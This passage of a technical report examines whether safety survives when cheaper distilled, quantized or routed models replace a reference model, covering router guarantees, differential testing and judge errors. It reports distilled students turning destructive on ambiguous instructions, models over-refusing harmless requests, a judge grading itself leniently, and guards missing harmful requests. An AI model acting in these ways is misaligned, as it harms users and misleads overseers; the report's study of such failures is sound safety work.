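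Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, but unsafe habits can pass the same way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students learned from the filtered records of agents with destructive habits. The students' rate of unsafe actions rose by 34 percentage points in one setting and 20 in another, though results varied a lot between training runs. They mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions but became destructive when their instructions were ambiguous. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour transfers even when the student writes all the training text itself and receives only the teacher's probabilities for it. It also found that the effects of training a model back towards good behaviour carry over broadly.

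Filtering the training data is therefore a weak safeguard, because in these experiments the data contained nothing a filter could recognize. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one family of small models. Filtering is still worthwhile for content that is visible in the text, but the operator also has to examine the student's behaviour, especially on ambiguous tasks, and record which teacher produced the data.

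These results are consistent with the finding that distillation tends to lose rare refusals. A teacher's love of cats affects everything it writes, so thousands of examples contain traces of it, but a refusal triggered by a rare request appears only when someone makes that request.

### Quantization and pruning

Operators can also shrink the reference model itself, by quantization or by pruning, which deletes weights that seem to matter little. Both start from the reference model's own weights, so the result should stay closer to the original than a new student would. The standard evidence, the 2024 study of flips by Dutta and colleagues, is now old and used models of the Llama 2 generation. Its tests had answer keys, so it provides little evidence about refusal. When developers use sample text to decide which digits or weights to drop, the sample has the same problem as a distillation set,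 because a weight that matters only for refusing rare requests will look unimportant on text that contains no such requests.

### Distilled safety checkers

A company that puts a guard model in front of its student may save money by using a distilled guard too. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that small distilled guards handle most inputs reliably but often fail on hard ones that the large guard judges correctly. An untrusted optimizer was safe to use only because its validator could be trusted. Here the guard is the validator, and the company has replaced it with a cheaper approximation as well.

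How much this matters depends on whether the student and the guard fail on the same requests. Suppose the student complies with 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and the small guard misses 10% of harmful requests. About 10 requests get past both if the failures are unrelated, but all 100 do if the guard misses the same requests the student complies with. Some overlap is likely, since an indirectly worded request is hard for any small model.

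SafeRoute, the guard router mentioned earlier, sends hard inputs to the large guard. Lee and colleagues report that it balances cost and safety better than the alternatives they tested. The system can still use the knowledge that distillation lost, but only for inputs that the router classifies as hard. If the router classifies a harmful request as easy, only the small guard checks it.

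## Statistical guarantees for a routed system

Most of the routers and cascades described so far come with no stated limit on how often they fail, with the database systems LOTUS and BARGAIN as exceptions. An operator can measure a violation rate on a test set, but a router that fails on 2% of the test requests may fail on 3% of the next million. Several groups have tried to turn such measurements into a promise of this form:

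P(violation rate among requests sent to the substitute > α) ≤ δ

With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the operator can be 90% confident that the substitute fails where the reference model would have succeeded on at most 5% of the requests it receives. α limits the share of requests with such failures, while δ allows for the chance that the operator set up the router with an unrepresentative sample. If 100 operators each drew their own sample and followed the same procedure, we would expect at most about ten to get a router that exceeds the 5% limit, and those operators couldn't tell from their samples.

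### From a sample to a limit

The sample is a *calibration set*, which consists of requests that the operator has kept out of the router's training, run through both models and graded. Suppose 100 of these requests would go to the substitute and 20 of them are violations. The measured rate is 20%, but a true rate of 25% could easily produce the same count. The *exact binomial bound* (or Clopper–Pearson bound) gives the highest true rate that is still plausible. For *k* violations among *n* requests, it is the rate at which

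P(*k* or fewer violations in *n* requests) = δ

At δ = 10%, 20 violations in 100 requests give a bound of about 26%, and 200 in 1,000 give about 22%. The bound also holds for small samples because it uses the exact binomial distribution.

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, a paper from the student workshop of the computational linguistics conference ACL, built a router around this bound. Their procedure has four steps:

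1. Run both models on questions with known answers. Label a question unsafe only if the cheap model is wrong and the expensive one is right.
2. Convert the text of each question into a list of 768 numbers, and train a simple classifier, the *gate*, to estimate from them how likely the question is to be safe.
3. On separate calibration questions, try each threshold for the gate's score, from the lowest up. Count the questions that reach the threshold and the unsafe ones among them, and compute the bound.
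4. Use the first threshold whose bound is at most α. If there is none, send everything to the expensive model.

The label follows case-by-case refinement, so a question that both models get wrong counts as safe.

Uddin and Bauer routed between Mixtral-8x7B and a 2023 version of GPT-4, which cost 24.5 times as much per question. They compared their method with ordinary tuning, which picks the lowest threshold whose measured violation rate is within the limit and leaves no margin for chance error in the measurement.

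| Questions and limit | Method | Sent to Mixtral | Violations among those | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), α = 30% | Exact bound | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| | Ordinary tuning | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| MMLU (general knowledge), α = 20% | Exact bound | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| | Ordinary tuning | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

On GSM8K, the exact bound kept the router within its limit and ordinary tuning did not. Uddin and Bauer call this their key finding, but the evidence for it is thin. Ordinary tuning sent about 670 of the roughly 1,100 test questions to Mixtral. The tuned router exceeded the limit by only 1.7 percentage points, while random sampling typically moves a rate measured on 670 questions by 1.8 points. Both results also come from a single split of the data, and one trial cannot show whether a procedure fails in at most 10% of trials.

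The limits are loose. If the router had sent every MMLU question to Mixtral, 21.6% would have resulted in violations, so the gate lowered the rate by only 2.5 points.

### Whether a limit is achievable

Before training a gate, an operator can work out how good it would have to be. Let π be the share of all requests that are safe to send to the cheap model. The violation rate can stay within α only if, at some threshold,

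share of safe requests accepted ÷ share of unsafe requests accepted ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

For Mixtral on GSM8K, π is 0.646 and α is 0.30, so the right-hand side is

(0.354 × 0.70) / (0.646 × 0.30) ≈ 1.28

The gate's acceptance rate for safe questions must be at least 1.28 times its rate for unsafe ones. If the required ratio were below 1, the operator could send everything to the cheap model and still meet the limit. For Code Llama 34B on MMLU, the required ratio is 10.92, because only 26.8% of the questions are safe to send to it. Uddin and Bauer consider a required ratio above 2 typically unachievable for a gate as simple as theirs.

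The same formula shows that a limit on rare failures can be demanding even when nearly every request is safe. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and the operator tolerates one violation in 10,000, the ratio is about 10, almost as high as Code Llama's.

### "Safety" here means accuracy

The guarantee in the paper's title covers whether answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions are correct. It does not cover refusal, and it does little for honesty because answers are graded as right or wrong.

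The same mathematics would work with a different label, such as "the reference model refuses and the substitute complies". Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, tested something close to this on 3,552 prompts, selected because the more helpful of two candidate replies was also the more harmful. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for helpfulness alone. When neither reply scored clearly higher, a "guardian" chose the safer one. After calibration on 500 prompts, the average loss from choosing the more harmful reply stayed within each limit they set.

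This shows that the approach can apply to harm, but in an easy setting. The system only had to choose between two existing replies, and the guardian used severity ratings that human annotators had already given them. A live service has neither ready-made replies nor human ratings of them. Overman and Bayati note that free-text answers would need specially designed loss measures.

### Searching for the threshold

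The guarantee also depends on how one searches for a threshold. Each test has up to a 10% chance of passing a threshold that is too low, so testing more thresholds raises the risk of an error. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the probability of at least one such error in *N* independent tests as 1 − (1 − δ)^*N*, which is 65% for ten tests at δ = 10%. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their requests, so the true figure for a router is lower, but it can still exceed 10%.

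The usual remedy is *fixed-sequence testing*. The search starts with the threshold most likely to be safe, here a high one that sends few requests to the cheap model, and lowers it step by step. In the *Learn then Test* (2021) procedure, the search stops at the first failed test. It can end on a threshold that is too low only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold it reaches, which happens with probability at most δ.

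Uddin and Bauer search in the opposite direction. They start with thresholds that send nearly everything to the cheap model, skip those that fail the test, and choose the first that passes. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026), which introduced the method, justifies this as fixed-sequence testing, but fixed-sequence testing requires the search to stop at the first failure.

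In the later paper, Uddin and Bauer rely instead on a monotonicity condition, that the violation rate never rises as the threshold rises. They checked this on their data for thresholds up to the chosen one, and it held at 99.3% of steps on GSM8K and 99.8% on MMLU. However, the check leaves out the thresholds above the chosen one, which a downward search would have had to pass first. If some of those fail, the chosen threshold may have passed by luck.

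It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Uddin and colleagues tested the method on 35 tables of numerical data with six definitions of an acceptable loss, using a small decision tree as the substitute for a much larger model. With α and δ both at 10%, the measured violation rate exceeded the limit in 7 (21%) of the 34 cases in which the router used the substitute. For limits of 20% or more, this happened in 7% to 12% of cases.

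The 21% is compatible with the guarantee, because under it a router that never uses the substitute counts as a success. Across all 210 cases, the share is about 3%. But the 21% is more relevant to an operator about to switch on a router that does use the substitute.

### Guarantees about other quantities

The related methods *CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025), *RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *C3PO* (Valkanas, Pal and colleagues, 2025) also set thresholds from calibration data, but they limit different things.

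| Method | What α limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CP-Router (Su and colleagues) | The chance that a shortlist of answers omits the right one | The omissions may cluster where the router trusts the cheap model |
| RACER (Hao and colleagues) | The chance that no selected model is right | The selected models may outvote the one that is right |
| C3PO (Valkanas and colleagues) | The chance that a request costs more than the budget | The answer may be wrong |

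CP-Router uses the cheap model to shortlist plausible answers to a multiple-choice question. If the shortlist has only one answer, the router accepts it. Otherwise, it typically sends the question to a reasoning model. The guarantee limits how often shortlists omit the right answer to a chosen rate, α. With α = 10%, the right answer may be missing from 100 shortlists in 1,000. Suppose 200 of the shortlists have a single answer and all 100 omissions are among them. Half the answers that the router accepts from the cheap model are then wrong, even though the guarantee holds. Su and colleagues also choose α by searching for the value that best separates easy from hard questions in the test set, whereas the theorem they cite is stated for an α fixed in advance.

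RACER selects a group of models for each request and combines their answers, usually by a vote. Uddin and Bauer classify it as needing the models' outputs before it can route. But Hao and colleagues build RACER on routers that score each model from the request alone, so in that respect it is closer to Uddin and Bauer's own method than they suggest.

C3PO doesn't need correct answers to the questions, because it measures quality as agreement with the strongest model. Valkanas and colleagues prove a separate bound on quality, but it is weak. In their example, with three models and 150 questions, the cascade may disagree with the strongest model up to 32 percentage points more often than it would with the best possible thresholds. By the same formula, reducing this gap to one point would take about 152,000 questions.

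CP-Router and RACER also limit only an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A procedure with a 1% failure rate on 90% of calibration sets and a 41% failure rate on the other 10% meets an average limit of 5%. It would not meet the promise at the start of this section with δ = 5%.

Guarantees also differ in whether they limit errors as a share of accepted answers or of all requests. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a model in a cascade that accepts 10 of 100 requests and gets two of them wrong. Its error rate is 20% of the answers it accepts but 2% of all requests. They use the share of all requests because it can be added up across the models in a cascade, so an operator can give each model part of the total limit and see which model exceeds its part. Measured against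 all questions, Uddin and Bauer's violation rate of 28.0% on GSM8K becomes 10.3%, and their 19.1% on MMLU becomes 17.2%.

Sun and colleagues handle selection more carefully than most. They choose thresholds on one set of data, test each model's share of the errors on another, and switch to a fallback if any model fails its test. But their main results use a limit of 45%, which would let the cascade accept wrong answers to almost half of all requests.

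### The price of rare failures

Limits of 20%, 30% or 45% may be tolerable for quiz questions. For dangerous requests an operator would want something much closer to zero, and the binomial bound shows what that costs. If *n* tests produce no violations at all, the bound at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3/*n*. Turning this around gives the number of tests needed.

| Limit on the violation rate | Tests needed with no violations | Tests needed with one violation |
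|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Even a good substitute may fail such a test. A substitute with a true violation rate of 1 in 50,000, one-fifth of the strictest limit in the table, has only a 55% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a violation.

Grading the answers costs more than running the models. At the prices in the first worked example, sending 30,000 requests to both Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 costs about $550. Grading the pairs of answers would take a person 500 hours at one minute per pair.

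Testing a separate limit on violations among harmful requests requires a sample of harmful requests. If one live request in 10,000 is harmful, collecting 300 of them by random sampling takes about three million requests, and collecting 30,000 takes about 300 million. Writing harmful requests for the test is much quicker, but they may not resemble the ones real users send.

### When live requests differ from the calibration set

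All these guarantees assume that calibration and live requests are *exchangeable*, meaning that if someone shuffled them together, no statistical pattern would reveal which were which. This assumption fails when a service gains customers in a new country, or when an attacker looks for wording that the gate has never scored. SCRouter's classifier, for example, was much less reliable on requests from new sources.

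If the operator knows how the mix of requests has changed, *weighted conformal prediction* can correct for the change. Suppose harmful requests make up 1% of the calibration set but 5% of live traffic, and the violation rate is 20% on harmful requests and 2% on the rest. The overall violation rate is then 2.2% on the calibration set but 2.9% on live traffic. Counting each harmful calibration request five times, and each of the others about 0.96 times, raises the calibration figure to 2.9%. Uddin and colleagues suggest this repair but warn that estimating the weights adds uncertainty. Weighting also cannot correct for kinds of request that are missing from the calibration set.

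Uddin and Bauer propose *adaptive conformal inference* for requests that change over time. It makes the router more cautious after an error and less cautious after a run of successes, so that the error rate approaches the target over the long run. To detect errors, the operator has to keep running the reference model on some live requests and grading both answers. The router becomes more cautious only after an error has occurred, which is acceptable when the error is a wrong date but much less so when it is instructions to make a weapon.

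### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

A limit on the overall violation rate allows much higher rates for some users. If 95% of requests are ordinary and have a violation rate of 1%, and the other 5% are medical and have a rate of 60%, the overall rate is just under 4%, so the router meets a 5% limit.

*A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* (Zeng and Jing, 2025) proves that, without assumptions about the data, a router with a guarantee for every individual request can use the cheap model with probability at most α on almost every request where that model's loss is too high. Such a guarantee is impractical because the router would have to detect nearly every failure in advance. The paper also shows that a guarantee for groups of requests is possible if the operator names the groups beforehand and each makes up a large enough share of traffic.

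Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* by giving each group its own threshold. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems divided by subject, separate thresholds kept the loss in every subject within a 5% tolerance, while a single shared threshold did not.

Each group needs its own calibration data. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and limiting violations to 1% in each would take about 300 tests with no violations per subject, or about 17,000 in all. Huang and colleagues' guarantee applies to each group separately, so with 57 groups and a 10% chance of error in each, as many as five or six could be expected to exceed the limit. Zeng and Jing's guarantee jointly covers all groups above the minimum size, but harmful requests may well be too few to reach that size.

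When no groups are specified, Huang and colleagues group requests by the cheap model's uncertainty. Harmful requests that the cheap model answers confidently would then be grouped with easy questions, and averaging over the group would again hide the violations.

Huang and colleagues' main formula for the bound is also unsuitable for rare failures because it uses a normal approximation, which they recommend for sufficiently large samples. If a sample contains no violations, the approximation puts the upper bound at zero, however small the sample is. By contrast, the exact binomial bound for 300 tests with no violations is 1%. The researchers also describe other bounds without this flaw.

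### Labels and changes of model

A bound computed from graded answers is only as reliable as the grading. If a judge model misses one violation in five, a 1% bound on the violations it reports corresponds to a 1.25% bound on actual violations. When failures are rare, false alarms distort the result even more. A judge that wrongly flags one clean answer in 1,000 will report about 30 violations in 30,000 clean tests, so a person has to review every flagged case before the operator can claim that no violations occurred.

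The guarantee also applies only to the models that the operator calibrated. *PAC Reasoning* (2025), which Huang and colleagues extend, requires both models, the score that decides between them and the loss measure to be fixed before calibration. If any of these changes, the operator may have to calibrate again. Even an update that looks minor can matter, as the many flips between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 showed. Updating the reference model can also create violations, because a question that both models used to get wrong becomes a violation if the reference model now gets it right and the other model still doesn't.

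Recalibration brings back the problem of repeated tests. An operator who tries ten substitutes on the same calibration set and deploys the one that passes has had ten chances to accept, by luck, one that exceeds the violation limit. To keep the original confidence, the operator can divide δ by ten for each test. With no violations allowed and a limit of 1 in 10,000, that raises the number of cases needed from about 30,000 to about 53,000.

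## Testing on cases the objective never measured

A statistical guarantee covers only requests like those in the calibration set. To test other requests, an operator has to create them, without known correct answers to check the results against. Compiler researchers have the same problem, since nobody knows in advance what a randomly generated program should print, but they have found several ways to test compilers anyway.

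### Finding compiler bugs without an answer key

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presented Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares what they print. Every program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables, so a compiler mistake almost anywhere in the program is likely to change it. If two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong, and with three or more, a majority vote usually identifies the faulty one.

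In three years, Csmith, which tests compilers with randomly generated C programs, found more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. One version of GCC, for example, miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. In CompCert, Csmith found errors in the unproved parts but none in the proved optimizations, even after about six years of processor time.

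The random programs exercised little compiler code that the standard test suites had missed. Yang and colleagues attribute the programs' success partly to unusual combinations of language features, which those suites rarely contain.

Voting works only if each program has a single correct output. The C standard of the time lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases where the compiler may choose between results, and most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them. Voting also fails if most of the compilers make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, probably because compilers differ in how they represent programs internally.

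A method called *equivalence modulo inputs* needs only one compiler. Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, call two programs *P* and *Q* equivalent for a set of inputs *I* if

for every input *i* in *I*, *P*(*i*) = *Q*(*i*)

The two programs may behave differently on any other input. This makes equivalent programs easy to produce:

1. Run a program on an input and record which lines it never reaches.
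2. Delete some of those lines at random.
3. Compile the original and the edited program, and run both on the same input.
4. If the outputs differ, the compiler has a bug.

The deleted lines cannot affect the result for that input. But the compiled code must work for any input, so the compiler analyses and optimizes the edited program as a whole, often differently from the original. One test program contained ten checks that would each stop it if a value was wrong. None of them was ever triggered, so the tool deleted the "stop" instruction from five. That made the function small enough for LLVM to inline, which exposed a conflict between two optimization passes. As a result, the compiled program no longer set up its data correctly.

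Le and colleagues found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM over eleven months, most of which made the compiler produce wrong code. The project's page at UC Davis now lists 1,602 bug reports for the two compilers, 1,007 of them fixed.

Random testing can still miss an error that only one combination of instructions triggers. In *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, Lopes and Regehr therefore generated every function of up to three instructions in a limited part of LLVM's language, about 44.8 million in total, using only two-bit or four-bit integers. They ran seven configurations of LLVM's optimizer on these functions and used Alive, the predecessor of Alive2, to check that each result refined the original, so they didn't need a known correct output for each function. They found six fixable bugs, and others that came from inconsistencies in LLVM's rules for undefined behaviour.

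### Running both models on the same requests

An operator can use Csmith's method by generating thousands of requests and running both the reference model and the substitute on them. The operator doesn't need Csmith's majority vote, because the reference model is the standard. If the two models' outcomes differ on 5% of 10,000 requests, a person only has to review those 500.

The method is difficult to apply to most requests because two different answers may both be acceptable. It works best where only one outcome is acceptable, such as extracting a date from a contract or refusing a plainly dangerous request.

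Exhaustive testing is also possible here on a small scale. An operator could combine 20 kinds of harmful request with ten phrasings and five languages, with and without typing errors, and test all 2,000 combinations. At the prices and lengths in the first worked example, running them on both Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 would cost about $37. These tests could catch failures like the one described earlier, where models refused a request in English but fulfilled it in Telugu.

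These tests look for failures that someone has already imagined. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a system that also searches for unexpected differences between a model and its modified version. It works in four steps:

1. Group prompts by topic and have both models answer them.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and have it describe how the two models differ.
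3. Give a second language model this description and new answers from the same group, without saying which model wrote them, and have it score how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other.
4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two models, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

To test the system, one copy of a model was instructed to adopt a hidden persona. The system identified the persona in all four runs for each of 36 personas.

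They then edited ten facts in a Llama model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional yes-or-no test showed almost no change. But the system found that the edited model often digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and was more likely to justify harm or deception.

They also compared Llama-3.1-8B with the student that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into it. Of 135 descriptions based on prompts about personality and values, about 108 passed the test. With these, the second language model could tell the student's answer from the original's 74% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The student rejected harm more consistently than the original. Kini and colleagues found a large loss of safety in distilled models, but their comparison was with models already trained to follow instructions, so whether a student counts as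 less safe depends on which model it replaces.

The choice of prompts also matters. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the system found no differences with the prompts about personality, but roughly ten with prompts that ask the model to complete a passage about a person or group. Pope and colleagues warn that their method examines typical answers and may miss rare failures. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares models through their APIs, using prompts from WildChat conversations. These prompts bring out general habits but may miss differences in a specialized field.

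Some large changes between model versions are easy to overlook. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether models preserve doctests, which are usage examples in a program's documentation that also serve as tests. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. An operator who checked only whether the code worked would have missed these changes.

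*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends checking for known failures with a fixed set of tests that runs automatically whenever the provider, model version, prompt templates or underlying documents change. The tests flag new factual errors, weakened refusals and similar problems, and ignore harmless changes of wording. This should stop old failures from returning unnoticed, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that fixed tests are not enough, so an operator would also need to test with newly generated requests.

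### Changing words that should not matter

Changing a request in a way that should not affect the answer is the closest equivalent of deleting unreached code. A model that refuses to help forge a prescription should also refuse when the request contains an extra space or names a different drug.

Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, used this method to compare successive versions of small text classifiers, which do jobs such as labelling a review as positive or negative. They retrained the original model, distilled the retrained model, and quantized the distilled one. At each step, they took texts that both the old and the new version labelled correctly and measured how often the label stayed the same after changes such as extra spaces, different capitalization and typing errors. They also made changes that should reverse the label, such as adding "not".

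There were 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Distillation caused the most and quantization only one. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of labels that stayed the same when the input had extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. The results show that accuracy and consistency can move in opposite directions, but these models are much simpler than chatbots, so the results don't show how often this happens when an operator replaces a chatbot.

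*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested current chatbots in this way. Its benchmark has 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture's layout, but require the same reasoning. Eighteen models each answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

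| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter consistency measure. Replacing Opus 5.5 with Haiku 5.5 would lower the single-try score by about 8 points and the consistency score by 21.

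A model's score for getting all 16 tries right can be low partly because small chances of failure add up. If every try by GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of success, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did much better because its failures were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time.

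The same arithmetic applies to tests of refusal. A reference model that refuses a harmful request 99% of the time has a 15% chance of failing at least once in 16 tries. An operator should therefore run the reference model through the test twice and count a substitute's failures as a loss only to the extent that they exceed those in the second run.

Lowering a model's reasoning effort, which is another way to save money, also reduced consistency. When Kelly and colleagues switched Claude Sonnet 5.5 from its highest effort setting to low, its score on all 16 tries fell from 68% to 35%. The model could still answer at least one question in nearly every family, so a test that gave it several chances would have shown almost no loss.

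Unlike Csmith's compilers, these models often failed on the same cases. In one family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once but had little trouble with the other three questions. So agreement between two models is weaker evidence of a right answer than agreement between two compilers.

Every question in the benchmark is harmless, but Opus 5.5 still refused 1.6% of the time. These refusals lowered its score on all 16 tries from 67.4% to 63.0% and account for most of the gap between it and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5, which scored 67.6%.

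These percentages don't apply to ordinary requests. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture. It is also hard to write variants that change nothing important, because a changed word might alter the task, unlike a deleted line of code that the program never reaches. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 families after a review for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task.

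### Holding out whole categories of harm

A live service may receive harmful requests on subjects missing from its router's training data. Rewording a request doesn't test for this because the subject stays the same. Researchers can simulate it by leaving whole categories of harm out of the training data.

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina did this with published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Their router estimates from a request's text how likely each model is to give a harmful answer, then picks the model with the lowest estimate. They compared it with the simplest alternative, sending every request to the single safest model.

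The result depends on how the researcher identifies that model. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 5% of requests in the training categories and 20% in a new category, while model B's rates are 8% and 10%. An operator who has only the training data will choose A, whereas a researcher who looks at the test results first will choose B. A router with a harm rate of 15% on the new category does better than A but worse than B.

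Bhatti and Vaddina call the model chosen from the training data the honest baseline. The other model is a hindsight baseline, which no operator could use because choosing it requires the test results. The table gives average harm rates on categories absent from training. For the smaller pools, the researchers drew 200 random sets of models.

| Models to choose from | Hindsight baseline | Router | Honest baseline |
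|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

The router does worse than the hindsight baseline and better than the honest one in every row. In each round of testing, at least one of the 44 models happened to give no harmful answers, so the hindsight baseline (the "false floor" of the title) is zero, and even a perfect router could only match it.

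Choosing a model with hindsight lowers the harm rate much less when the test requests resemble the training requests, because the model that was safest in training is then usually among the safest in the test. In a separate comparison, it lowered the rate by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points when the researchers split the requests at random, and by 4.5 to 11.3 points when they held out whole categories.

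### Why the router settles on one model

The router's small lead over the honest baseline owes almost nothing to matching requests with models. Bhatti and Vaddina gave the router a setting *s* between 0 and 1 that controls how much it relies on the individual request:

score of a model = *s* · (predicted harm on this request) + (1 − *s*) · (average predicted harm on all requests)

The router picks the model with the lowest score. If *s* is 0, each model's score is the same for every request, so one model answers them all. When the researchers tuned *s* on the training categories, the best value was almost always 0.

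The predictions were too weak on unfamiliar subjects to be worth following. The predictor ranked a request that led to a harmful answer above one that did not 86% of the time in familiar categories, but only 65% of the time in new ones. Guessing would give 50%. In 82% to 91% of the tests with small pools, the router sent every request to the same model that the honest baseline had chosen. Most of the router's average lead over the baseline came from the remaining tests, in which it usually sent every request to a different single model.

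With a random split, by contrast, the router often used several models and beat even the hindsight baseline on average. So routing for safety can work on familiar kinds of requests, but it helps little with new kinds of harm, where the operator needs it most.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When the researchers repeated the comparison on seven sets of safety tests, three met a preset criterion for a clear extra loss from holding out categories, and a fourth passed a statistical test added later. In the main data, much of the effect comes from copyright requests, which make up 100 of the 393. Without them, the extra loss for pairs of models falls from 4.1 points to 1.1.

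Bhatti and Vaddina recommend that researchers state in advance which categories they will hold out, and fix the baseline using only the training data. They also recommend reporting any hindsight result separately and publishing the outcome for each request, so that readers can redo the comparison.

### The safest model refuses more harmless requests

Of the 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A likely reason is that a test of only harmful requests counts every refusal as correct. A model that refuses every request mentioning poison will avoid some harmful answers, but it will also turn away a parent whose child has swallowed detergent. Choosing the lowest harm rate therefore favours cautious models as well as models that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

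### Errors by automated judges

All the harm rates in Bhatti and Vaddina's main comparison come from two language models that judged every answer. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if either judge marked it harmful. The judges agreed on 82.8% of the answers, but the rankings of the 44 models depended on which judge's grades were used. The two lists of the five safest models shared three models, and the two lists of the five models least prone to refusing harmless requests shared only one.

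The main result also depends on the judge. When whole categories are held out, the advantage of hindsight with all 44 models is 11.3 points under the combined grades but only 1.2 points under one judge alone. The results for pairs of models are more stable. Their advantage is 2.9 points under one judge and 4.3 under the other when whole categories are held out, compared with 0.2 under either judge when the split is random.

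A disagreement on 17% of answers is far larger than the violation rates of 1% or less that an operator would want to verify. Comparing the reference model and the substitute on the same requests cancels out some of the judge's errors if it is equally lenient with both, but not if it favours one model's answers. In another dataset that Bhatti and Vaddina used, the judge also graded its own behaviour and recorded fewer than half as many failures for itself as for the other models on average. The data cannot show whether it was safer than they were or more lenient with itself. An operator can reduce the risk of favouritism by choosing a judge unrelated to either model.

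Judges do better when each question has one right answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded answers against a reference answer or a set of criteria. Claude Fable 5.2 later flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct, or about 0.3% of all answers. A strict measure still magnifies these possible mistakes, because about 5% of the sets of 16 tries would contain at least one if they were spread evenly.

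Pope and colleagues treat the judge as a noisy measuring instrument. They hide which model wrote each answer, test on new answers, and correct for the number of tests. This guards against chance errors, but if the judge can't detect a kind of harm, it will miss that harm however many answers it scores. Reviewing only the answers the judge rejected, as in the check on *Humanity's First Exam*, cannot reveal this problem, so a person has to read a sample of the answers the judge accepted.

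## Fallback and disclosure in deployed systems

When a validator rejects an optimized program, the compiler can use the original instead, which Leroy proved is always safe. A cascade does the same when it passes a doubtful answer to the reference model. Some AI services do the opposite when a safety check fires, moving the request from their best model to a weaker one.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, then available only to selected partners, but has extra safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. At launch, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead whenever a classifier flagged a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to distil Fable, and that users would always learn of the switch.

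In a compiler, the source program is both the standard of correctness and the safe version to fall back on. With Fable, those roles belong to different models. When a user asks how to make a virus more infectious, Fable is the stronger model, but its fallback, Opus, is safer because a better answer is more dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable could give a malicious user abilities not available anywhere else, while the fallback model cannot help as much.

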